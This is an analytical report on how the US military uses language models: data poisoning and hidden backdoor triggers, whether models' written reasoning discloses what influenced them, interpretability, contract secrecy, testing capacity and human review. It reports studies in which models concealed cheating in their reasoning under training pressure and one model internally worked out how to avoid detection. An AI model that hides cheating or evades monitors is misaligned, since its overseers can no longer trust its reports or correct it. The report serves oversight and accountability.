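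Another part of the guidance now looks unreliable. The agencies advise adding enough clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, the 250-document study found that outnumbering the poison made little difference, and in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, doing so activated the backdoor. Dilution should therefore not be treated as a safeguard. The idea has some merit, because training on clean data after the poison, instead of mixing the two, did weaken one backdoor. That result also casts doubt on DFRLab's claim that complete retraining is the only cure.

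Comparing several models is more promising, and the department now has several vendors. The NSA reasons that poison may affect only some of the models, leaving the majority accurate. That holds if the models learned from different data, but vendors that train on the same public archive may end up with the same poison. Two models given the same false document will also probably agree, so a useful comparison would change the documents as well as the model, for example by asking one model to answer from intercepts and another from satellite reporting.

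Researchers are also trying to detect poisoning from a model's internal activity. *RevPRAG* (2024) proposes analysing this activity as the model answers, to recognise when retrieved text has misled it. A headquarters would need access to that activity, but customers who use a commercial model through the cloud normally see only the text it produces.

### Why poisoning looks like ordinary error

Poisoned data and hallucination can lead a model to produce the same fluent, false sentence, and nothing in the sentence identifies the cause. An out-of-date target entry can also mislead a model just as an enemy's forgery would.

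Ordinary errors are probably far more common than poisoned answers, which makes an attack hard to notice. Suppose a staff asks a model 10,000 questions, the model gets 5% of them wrong for innocent reasons, and an adversary has poisoned one answer. The 5% is roughly the share of answers Gemini 4 Carbon got wrong in AA-Omniscience, and the single attack is hypothetical. The staff would have about 500 ordinary errors and one hostile one. An officer who assumed that each mistake was innocent would nearly always be right, but would miss the attack.

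As a rule of thumb, the guidance treats a slow decline in a system's accuracy as a sign of data drift, meaning that the training data no longer matches the world, and an abrupt change as a sign of an attack. The rule can catch an attack that quickly changes overall accuracy, but it misses a backdoor, which leaves average accuracy untouched, and a poisoned document that affects the answer to only one question. It can also raise false alarms when the department installs a new model, because each version can change the answers abruptly.

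More testing does not solve the problem of a hidden trigger. If a model writes 3,000 flawless summaries, testers can infer that ordinary errors are rare, but they learn nothing about how the model would respond to a trigger phrase that appeared in none of those tests.

Investigators have the best chance of detecting poisoned data when the model retrieved it from a collection, because the false document still exists. If the software kept a record, they can look up which passages the model received, where each came from and when it entered the collection. They would have good reason to suspect poisoning if several new documents from unfamiliar sources all answered one sensitive question in the same way. If the false claim is in the model's parameters, there is no document to find. Investigators can rephrase the question and put it to other models, but a consistent wrong answer could come from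 an enemy's web pages or from an honest mistake that many websites copied.

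## Why a model's explanation does not reveal its reasons

Someone who doubts a language model's answer can ask how the model reached it, and the model will produce a clear list of reasons. It generates that list the same way it generated the answer, by predicting what text should follow, so the reasons can be sensible without describing what led to the answer. A model is opaque when users cannot find out why it gave a particular answer. Opacity is especially a problem in intelligence work, where analysts have to show what their conclusions are based on.

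### What an audit means in intelligence work

To audit an intelligence report is to check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. After the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, Congress ordered regular reviews of how well analysts do this, according to NIU, the National Intelligence University. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.)

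The directive requires analysts to describe their sources, including how old the information is and whether someone may be trying to deceive them. They must express uncertainty in set terms, so that "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. They must also separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements, and explain what happens to a judgement if an assumption is wrong.

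A language model can partly meet the rule on sources. When it answers from retrieved documents, it can list them for the reader to open, but it cannot name a source for something it learned in training. A citation also doesn't show that the document affected the answer, since the model might have written the same thing without it.

The rule on uncertainty is easier to test, even though a model may write "likely" only because the word is common in such reports. A headquarters could collect 200 forecasts that a model called likely and count how many came true. If between 110 and 160 did, the model would be using the word roughly in line with the directive. Analysts may also state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, which differs from the probability of the event. A model that cannot reliably report the basis for its judgement has little ground for stating that confidence.

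A model can also put facts under one heading and judgements under another, and a reader can check the facts against the documents. Unstated assumptions are harder to find because nothing on the page points to them. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, discussed this standard in a report on whether AI can follow the directive, and called for an update to clarify who is responsible for the analysis. An Air Force intelligence unit asked in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* how anyone could verify that a model complies.

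A newer directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires intelligence agencies to make their AI auditable "for performance and compliance with relevant guidance". An agency could do that with error counts and logs, without knowing why the model gave a particular answer. Staff remain accountable for conclusions they reach with AI. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the material, unless security prevents it. The commanders who received the false report about a Chinese ship apparently got no such notice, though it is unclear whether the directive covered an analyst at a special operations command. Some of the directive's requirements may have changed, because President Trump has since replaced the Biden-era memorandum it builds on.

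Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, writes that current policy and methods offer no way to answer the question "How do we audit AI's influence?" Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, wants analysts to mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* would also have them explain why they chose a particular model. Such records would help a reviewer see what the analyst typed and what the model returned, but would not show what in the prompt produced the answer.

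A model's reasons for stating a simple fact don't matter as long as the evidence supports it. If a manifest lists vacuum pumps, nobody needs to know how the model came to mention them. The reasons matter more for judgements, such as whether a brigade is about to move, because the same evidence can support several conclusions. The reader then has good reason to ask whether the answer came from the evidence or from a theory that the analyst typed into the question.

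### Why the model's numbers do not explain an answer

Foreign Policy compares a language model with an aircraft's autopilot. After an autopilot fails, investigators can go through its code and find which sensor reading or pilot action caused the response. If it pushed the nose down, for example, they might trace the recorded airspeed through the code to an engineer's rule that lowers the nose when the speed drops below a limit. They could then decide whether the rule was bad or the airspeed reading was false.

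Investigators with full access to a language model could also repeat its calculation, so they would not be short of data. But as ARI points out, developers train these models instead of programming them, and there is no written rule to find. What the investigators would have is a very large amount of arithmetic. As a rough guide:

Operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

A model with 100 billion parameters that handles 1,000 tokens performs about 200 trillion operations. Each is a simple multiplication or addition that the computer does correctly. None is labelled "fuel trucks" or "the colonel's opinion", and the same parameters help to produce answers on unrelated subjects. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the research page of an Anthropic team working on this problem, describes it as a surprising fact about large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

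### Whether models mention what influenced them

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. They can't observe those influences directly, so they introduce one themselves and check whether the model mentions it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, mentions what influenced their answers. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, each hint pointing to one of the answers. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

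Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download, most of them newer. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that wrong answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of added text:

| Hint added to the question | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
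|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 54% |
| A data label gives this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79% |

Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

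The influences the models disclosed least are common in a headquarters, which usually has an earlier assessment and a senior person with an opinion. Under Directive 203, analysts should be alert to "influence by existing analytic positions or judgments". Yet when the models Young tested followed an answer presented as an earlier one, they acknowledged it only about a third of the time.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment and 39% in Chen's, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Grading Young's cases differently raised the overall figure from 70% to 83%. Neither team used intelligence questions, so these figures are not reliable estimates for a military system. But no model in either experiment acknowledged every hint.

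People who see only the final answer learn even less. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the final answers may omit the hint simply because they are short and leave out most of the working.

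It is still worth reading the reasoning when the product shows it, because a mention of the section chief's opinion is a useful warning, although the lack of one offers little reassurance. Suppose that the chief's opinion changes 300 of a model's 1,000 answers, and that the reasoning mentions this 54% of the time, as with the professor in Young's experiment. The reader would learn of 162 cases and miss 138. If the reasoning never mentions the opinion when it had no effect, the missed cases would be among 838 answers whose reasoning does not mention the chief. For those answers, the chance that the opinion changed the answer would be about 16%, down from 30% for all answers. At the 25% rate that Chen's team found for Claude, the chance would fall only to 24%.

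A vendor can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less revealing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used in any product, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its results. Cheng (2026) quotes the main findings in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs that the model was cheating on its tasks increased by about a quarter during the run, but the reasoning used 61% fewer words associated with cheating. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11% to 36%. How often the model wrote about cheating changed little in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the omissions. A headquarters that sees fewer signs of cheating in a model's reasoning after an update cannot assume that the new version behaves better.

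### What interpretability can do so far

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, often by examining its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes training Claude to turn its own activations into readable descriptions. An autoencoder converts something into another form and then tries to rebuild the original from it, so a description scores well if the activations can be rebuilt from it. Such a description could still include wrong details.

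Researchers have used the method to find things that the models' answers did not show. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. This is fairly close to tracing a fault in an autopilot. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was internally working out how to avoid detection.

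The descriptions are hard to verify. As Anthropic acknowledges, researchers do not know in advance what an activation represents, so they have no correct answer to compare a description with. Analysts could rarely use the method themselves, because vendors normally give customers only the text a model produces.

### Four checks a user can make

A user can still learn something by experimenting with the model from outside. Suppose an analyst asks whether a foreign brigade will move to the border within two weeks, and adds that the section chief expects it to. The software fetches four documents:

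- a satellite report of fuel trucks arriving at the brigade's garrison
- an intercepted call in which an officer tells his wife he will be away from the 12th
- an informer's claim that the brigade has orders for the border
- a newspaper notice of an annual exercise that starts on the 12th

The model rates a move to the border "very likely" and cites the trucks and the call. The analyst does not know that the informer is lying, or that the answer would have been "roughly even chance" without the remark about the section chief.

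**Opening the cited sources** would show the analyst that the officer never said where he was going, so the call does not support a move to the border in particular. This check is good at catching invented or stretched claims. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* already requires analysts to give readers enough detail to find and retrieve the sources. But the citations lead only to the trucks and the call, so the analyst could easily miss the newspaper notice, which offers an innocent explanation for both. The analyst would also learn nothing about the effect of the chief's opinion.

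Anyone repeating the question should start a new conversation each time, because the model may repeat an earlier answer that is still in the conversation. If the model answers "very likely" 80% of the time and "roughly even chance" the rest, the chance that n attempts all produce "very likely" is 0.8ⁿ. That is 51% for three attempts and 11% for ten, so three matching answers are weak evidence that the model is consistent. Even ten would not expose the problem here, because every prompt contains the remark about the chief.

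**Changing one input.** If the analyst deletes that remark and most of ten new answers say "roughly even chance", the remark was influencing the model, whatever its explanation said. Chen's and Young's experiments use the same comparison, which is the most direct test of causes that a user has. The analyst could also remove each document in turn. If the answer changed without the informer's claim, the analyst would know to examine the informer more closely, even though the model had not cited him. If the answer stayed the same without the intercepted call, the model may have cited evidence it did not rely on, or the other documents may have been enough to make up for the missing call.

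For this check, the analyst has to guess what to change. With four documents and one remark, the analyst could test all 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but 50 passages have more than 1,000 trillion. The analyst also has to repeat each version several times to tell a real effect from chance. Ten attempts at the original prompt and at each of five altered ones would make 60 answers, which an analyst on GenAI.mil might have to collect by hand. The check also shows only what the answer depends on, not whether it should, since a sound answer may change when the satellite report is missing.

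**Asking a second model.** Another vendor's model might mention the newspaper notice and rate an exercise as more likely. The analyst would then have evidence that the first answer left out, but would still have to decide which model was right. Agreement between the models would be weaker evidence if both had received the same documents and the same remark about the chief. Pfaff recommends combining several models with human judgement, so that the tools do not push all analysts towards the same answer.

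None of the four checks would show that the informer is lying. The analyst would need evidence from outside the prompt, such as the informer's past record or a new satellite picture.

### Human judgement is opaque too

Nobody can trace an analyst's judgement through brain cells either, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had mattered. This is much the same experiment as the one with planted hints, and the people were no better than the models at reporting what had influenced them.

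Intelligence analysts have this problem too. NIU reports that analysts and agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently because Directive 203 did not define them. A model is easier to examine than a person in one respect, because the analyst in the example can delete the section chief's opinion from the prompt and ask again, but cannot make a colleague forget it.

The objection does rule out demanding completely transparent reasoning from a model, since no analyst could provide it. But it does not make models and analysts equally trustworthy. A supervisor can ask an analyst what she read, whom she spoke to and what would change her mind, then check her answers against the files and her colleagues' memories. A model will also answer these questions, but its replies are new text that may have no connection to how it produced the original answer.

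An analyst also builds up a personal track record. Testers can measure a model on far more questions than a person could answer in a career, which may make its record better evidence. But that record no longer applies once a new version replaces the model.

The clearest difference between an analyst and a model is that the analyst can be held responsible. Intelligence agencies regularly evaluate analysts' reports, and an ombuds at ODNI looks into complaints of bias or political pressure. An analyst who hides a weak source risks her reputation and perhaps her job, so she has a reason to be careful that a model lacks. These pressures don't guarantee honesty, because they can also lead people to invent better reasons afterwards.

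When an analyst works with a model, readers have more trouble telling whose reasons a report contains. Pfaff argues that generative AI influences how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion. An analyst may sincerely explain her judgement without realising how much of it came from the model's first draft. A log of her exchange with the model would show what it wrote, but not what she would have thought without it. If she noted her provisional view before opening the model, a reviewer could at least see what changed.

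## What contracts, secrecy and testing allow outsiders to check

An analyst can probe a model's answer by changing the prompt and asking again, but this requires access to the model and the documents it used. Researchers, journalists and most members of Congress have neither. They could not use even a perfect method for explaining a model's answers unless the vendor and the Defense Department cooperated.

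### Who can see what

Vendors know the most about how a model was made. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep their leading models' parameters and most details of the training data private, partly because competitors could copy them. A customer can question such a model but cannot search its training data for a planted document.

Once a model is on a classified network, its vendor may know little about how people use it. Anthropic told the court in California that it could not see the department's prompts. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike on the Minab school, he said he did not know. The engineers best able to diagnose a fault in Claude might therefore never see the faulty answer. OpenAI may see more through its cleared staff and safety software, but it is unclear how much of that can reach its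 researchers.

Outside researchers mostly have to test the commercial versions instead. Openly available models, such as those from Reflection, are a partial exception because anyone can download one and examine its parameters, though not the instructions and data that the department adds.

Outsiders also lack a list of what to examine. Other federal agencies have to compile inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Even the department's research and engineering office, run by Emil Michael, estimates that it knows of roughly 70% to 80% of what the armed services are developing in AI and three other advanced technologies, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

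### Contracts that come out late and redacted

The department made the July 2025 deals through "other transaction agreements", to which most federal purchasing rules do not apply. Their greater flexibility over intellectual property and accounting can attract companies that rarely work for the government. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

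Heidy Khlaaf noted in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that experimental projects may not require testing or a risk assessment. Khlaaf argued that the Defense Department's deals needed both, because the department had announced that the models would address "critical national security challenges".

The Intercept had to sue to get the contracts, and published its account of them more than a year after the companies signed. The government redacted parts of the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It blacked out everything under the heading "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether that section lets OpenAI inspect how the department uses its models, lets the department inspect OpenAI, or does something else.

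None of the released papers for Google or xAI has such a section. Its absence is weak evidence about the oversight of their models, because the government had not yet released either company's agreement for classified networks.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One clause in OpenAI's contract caused a separate dispute. In September 2026 The Intercept reported that an updated version of the contract, labelled P00003, required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

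A model refuses when it declines a request, usually on grounds of safety. The rate is:

Refusal rate = requests refused ÷ requests made

A model's refusal rate depends on what people ask. A model could refuse almost nothing during a day of summarizing intelligence and still refuse every request to plan an attack on a hospital. The document gave no target figure for refusals and did not describe the requests the department had in mind.

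Khlaaf told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have a milder meaning, because military staff have lawful reasons to ask about explosives and air strikes. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help rank targets for drone strikes, and a targeting section could not use a model that always refused such requests. But the clause did not distinguish refusals that obstruct lawful work from those worth keeping, such as a refusal that stops a war crime.

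OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be a draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the department had agreed to remove it. Jacob Bliss, a spokesperson for the department, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

Several facts also suggest that the document was final. The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts. Both sides had signed a separate document, dated 6 February 2026, agreeing to an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Defense Department confirmed to The Intercept that the version with the clause was the signed one.

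Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Michael, then suggested the document might be a draft, but said he was not sure. He promised a full explanation and later stopped replying. Days after the first retraction, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

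Outsiders cannot tell which version the two sides signed. The signature page shows that OpenAI agreed to P00003, but nothing public connects that page to the disputed document, which shows what one version of P00003 contained. An agency can easily release the wrong file, and both parties deny that the contract contains the clause. But both hold the signed copy, and neither gave it to The Intercept. The 27 February version has the same heading about Mission Models, but all the text beneath it is blacked out.

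The denials also differ in scope. If OpenAI had accepted the clause on 6 February and the parties had dropped it three weeks later, Bliss's statement about active contracts would still be true, but Evans's statement that OpenAI "has never agreed" to such language would be false. Even OpenAI says the department proposed the wording. The department evidently wanted a model that refused less, so refusals that researchers measure in the public ChatGPT may not occur in the military version.

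### Who tests the models before use

In an August 2026 article on the Pentagon's AI capacity, Kane and Chaudhry conclude that no part of the department can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required. They identify two offices that might do the work.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary, which gives the office some independence from the people buying the weapons.

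On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid fielding of weapons. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

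The size of the cut to the Pentagon's testing office depends on who is counted. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO figures showing that civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, a cut of about three-quarters. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports a total staff, including military personnel, of 94 before the order and 46 after it, a cut of about half.

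GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programs to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months and had less room in secure facilities for classified work. These employees have an interest in a larger office, but the staffing figures support their account.

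The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the congressional armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). GAO found that several factors contributed to the drop, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing.

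These findings concern weapons, and the office was never a dedicated tester of chatbots. Kane and Chaudhry write that it has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. Having fewer staff makes it less likely to adapt them.

The other candidate is the Responsible AI Office within CDAO. Kane and Chaudhry report that it has taken on the job in practice and began developing clearer testing procedures in spring 2026, but lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. CDAO also runs GenAI.mil and promotes its use, so the Responsible AI Office would be judging its own organisation's product.

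Before the recent rush, the Department of Defense OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) found that CDAO was overdue with governance work. In June 2026 the department's inspector general began checking which recommendations from that report and four others remained open, according to the Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026).

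CDAO has occasionally published test findings. In January 2025 it announced that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tried language models for military medicine and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. CDAO had released no error rates for GenAI.mil by June 2026.

Memorandum 11 settles who writes the testing methods, but not who must test a particular model before a headquarters uses it or whether anyone will publish the results. Kane and Chaudhry write that it names no office responsible for assurance, but the text published by the White House is slightly more specific. President Trump told the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a joint strategy for risk management and assurance. He also told the defense secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national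 intelligence to submit standard testing methods by 3 October 2026, for publication "where appropriate".

Congress tried to fill part of the gap with the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which provided for a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for oversight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department had set up none of them by August, though all three deadlines had passed.

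The department therefore relies heavily on benchmarks from vendors, who have an interest in good results. White House budget officials advise agencies to run independent tests on data that resembles real use and that the vendor cannot access, so the vendor cannot tune its model to the questions. But GAO reports that officials at the government's standards institute say universal tests for AI do not yet exist, because the systems vary so much.

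A narrow test can still be useful. In 2024 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps compared Maven with human analysts and found that Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for the analysts. The test covered computer vision, not language models, but it compared people and software on the same kind of work. The published figures for language models in military use include no such comparison.

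### No public count of failures

There appears to be no public system for reporting failures of military AI. In Memorandum 11, Trump defined "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but the term appears nowhere else in the published text. A classified annex may use it. Trump also ordered a policy on AI in national security systems that includes "reporting requirements", but did not specify whether these cover failures.

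The US Air Force has long published data on its serious aircraft accidents and flying hours, so outsiders can calculate an accident rate and see whether it is rising. For language models, they have only leaks, such as the account four people gave CNN of the false report on a Chinese ship.

In a student policy memo, Solomon proposes formal incident reports and an independent committee that would investigate failures and publish its findings. The committee would also keep a central log of all military output from language models for at least five years. The log would help investigators reconstruct what a model had produced for a staff, but would also put a great deal of secret material in one place, where a spy could steal it. Each command could instead keep its own log and send the committee only a count of serious errors and the number of outputs it had checked.

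The count would still miss errors that nobody noticed, and a command that checked more carefully would appear to have a worse model. Commands would also need to make random checks.

### What a new vendor does to old lessons

When the department moved its classified work off Claude, staff who knew where it failed had to learn about its replacements. Michael told reporters that ChatGPT and Grok "each have different attributes depending on the mission", according to Vincent.

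Suppose an intelligence section finds that its model summarises equipment reports well but tends to drop caveats about human sources. Its officers learn to check for missing caveats. A replacement model might keep the caveats but confuse two units with similar names. The officers would keep looking for the old mistake, find none and perhaps trust the new model too much.

Some of what they learned would still apply, including which documents are out of date, which tasks are hard and which errors would do the most harm. If they had saved the prompts on which the old model failed, they could run them on the new one. Passing would show that the new model avoids the old mistakes, but the section would need fresh material to find new ones.

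In April 2026 GAO found that the department did not systematically record lessons from buying AI, because its policies did not require this. Officials working on Maven learned that their early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to account, and began adding performance measures to later ones. Without a shared record, another program could repeat the mistake. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to collect such lessons.

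What outsiders know about a model also becomes less useful when the model changes. The US Forces Japan planners described what Claude did with their campaign frames, but nobody has published a repeat of the exercise with the models that replaced it.

Michael replies that relying on one model was itself a mistake. With several vendors, a command can switch when a model falls behind its rivals, develops a fault or is withdrawn by its maker. This is a strong argument for having alternatives ready, but each one needs its own tests. Kane and Chaudhry note that the department added vendors to its most secret networks without a matching increase in evaluation staff.

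A rough calculation shows the scale of the work. Suppose the department uses models from four vendors, each releasing four versions a year, and tests every version for five uses. If each test takes the 3,000 clean results needed to rule out a dangerous-error rate above one in 1,000, the total is:

Outputs to check per year = 4 × 4 × 5 × 3,000 = 240,000

At 15 minutes each, the checks would take 60,000 hours, or about 33 people working full time for a year. At an hour each, they would take about 133 people. Either is more than the operational test office's 30 civilians could do, but small for a department with some 3 million people. The department could also reduce the number of checks by testing only the versions it intends to deploy, or by accepting a higher error rate for less dangerous work.

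### The case for secrecy

The department has good reasons to hide some of this information. An enemy who knew which model a headquarters used, which documents the model retrieved and which questions it answered badly could aim false material at those weaknesses. Detailed test results could show an enemy how to attack the model. Publishing a model's parameters would let rivals use it and search it for weaknesses. The lawmakers who criticised the cuts to the test office accept that some of its findings must be classified.

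Inspectors general can still examine classified programs, and GAO worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities when choosing which purchases to review. In February 2026 the Department of War's inspector general completed the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*. Both the report and its one recommendation, which remains open, are classified. Outsiders know that the inspector general recommended a change, but not whether the problem was a dangerous error or an administrative one.

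These reasons do not justify every redaction. Corporate confidentiality protects a company's commercial position, and a clause about refusals or oversight may reveal little that would help an enemy. The operational test office also has decades of experience in deciding what the public can see. By law, when its annual report is classified, it must also give Congress an unclassified version. But by 31 July 2026 the department had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, and the lawmakers asked Hegseth in their letter to explain why.

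The department could apply the same separation to language models. It could publish how many versions it had tested, who tested them and the error rate for broad kinds of work, such as translation or summarising, while keeping the prompts and documents secret. An adversary would learn something from those figures, but much less than from the test material.

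## Whether human review catches the errors

Cooper's case for rapid adoption and Denzel's for a limited role both rely on people to catch a model's mistakes. Strict safety standards would require someone to measure how well people catch them. Vice President J.D. Vance also wants military personnel to make the final decision on targets, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*.

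The final say protects nobody if the person who has it cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to examine the evidence, information that did not come from the model, enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a mistake, and the authority to stop the process. The officials who halted the boarding of the Chinese ship seem to have had all four, though barely enough time. Before the school strike in Minab, vetting was optional, so nobody had to seek independent information such as a recent satellite picture.

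A reviewer who has a model's summary but not the source documents can find contradictions in the summary, but can't find a warning in the documents that the model left out, even with plenty of time.

Staff may lack expertise in the areas where they use the models most, like the officers in Chapa and Cantu's study who used the tool outside their own fields. A headquarters would need someone from the relevant field to check the output.

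An officer can also have the authority to reject a recommendation and rarely use it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame the 2003 Patriot accidents partly on an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. Commanders can also discourage rejections by pressing for speed, since a reviewer who rejects many proposals slows the work. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, a former senior military official says that about two weeks into a war, when a force has worked through its prepared list of targets, commanders start asking how fast the staff can generate more.

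### Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and a commander wants a person to spend 20 minutes on each within 24 hours. The 20 minutes is illustrative, enough to open a few sources and look at a recent picture.

Hours of review = 1,000 × 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 333

This work would keep 14 people reviewing at all times if it were spread evenly over the day. If we also assume that each person can do six hours of careful review a day, allowing for sleep, meals and briefings, the headquarters needs 56 reviewers. The table applies the same assumptions to the average number of targets that US forces struck per day in Iran and to the latest daily targeting pace that Project Maven reports.

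| Targets per day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed | With a second, separate reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 113 | 19 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 56 | 112 |
| 5,000 | 1,667 | 278 | 556 |

The Defense Department could afford 56 reviewers. With them, the Army's 20-person Maven team would still be far smaller than the 2,000-person staff of 2003. But if the same 20 people had to do the reviewing, they would have about seven minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and less than a minute and a half at 5,000, even if they did nothing else.

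Targets also arrive unevenly. If 500 of the 1,000 came in during the last four hours, the headquarters would need 42 people reviewing at once in those hours. A staff normally considers more targets than it strikes, so the row for 340 understates the work in Iran.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* ranks this tendency, called automation bias, as the chief danger when people and machines work together. People can also reject a machine's good advice, which is known as algorithm aversion.

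Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on the problem, published in 2024. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer.

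In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished extensive testing or was still in training, and whether it was right.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's knowledge and experience of AI. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. People were more likely to switch in harder rounds and less likely to if they had done well during practice.

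These percentages measure how often people changed their minds, whether the advice was right or wrong. They are not error rates, because switching from a wrong answer to a right one is a good use of the AI.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

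The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but it works only if officers know how well a tool has done in tests.

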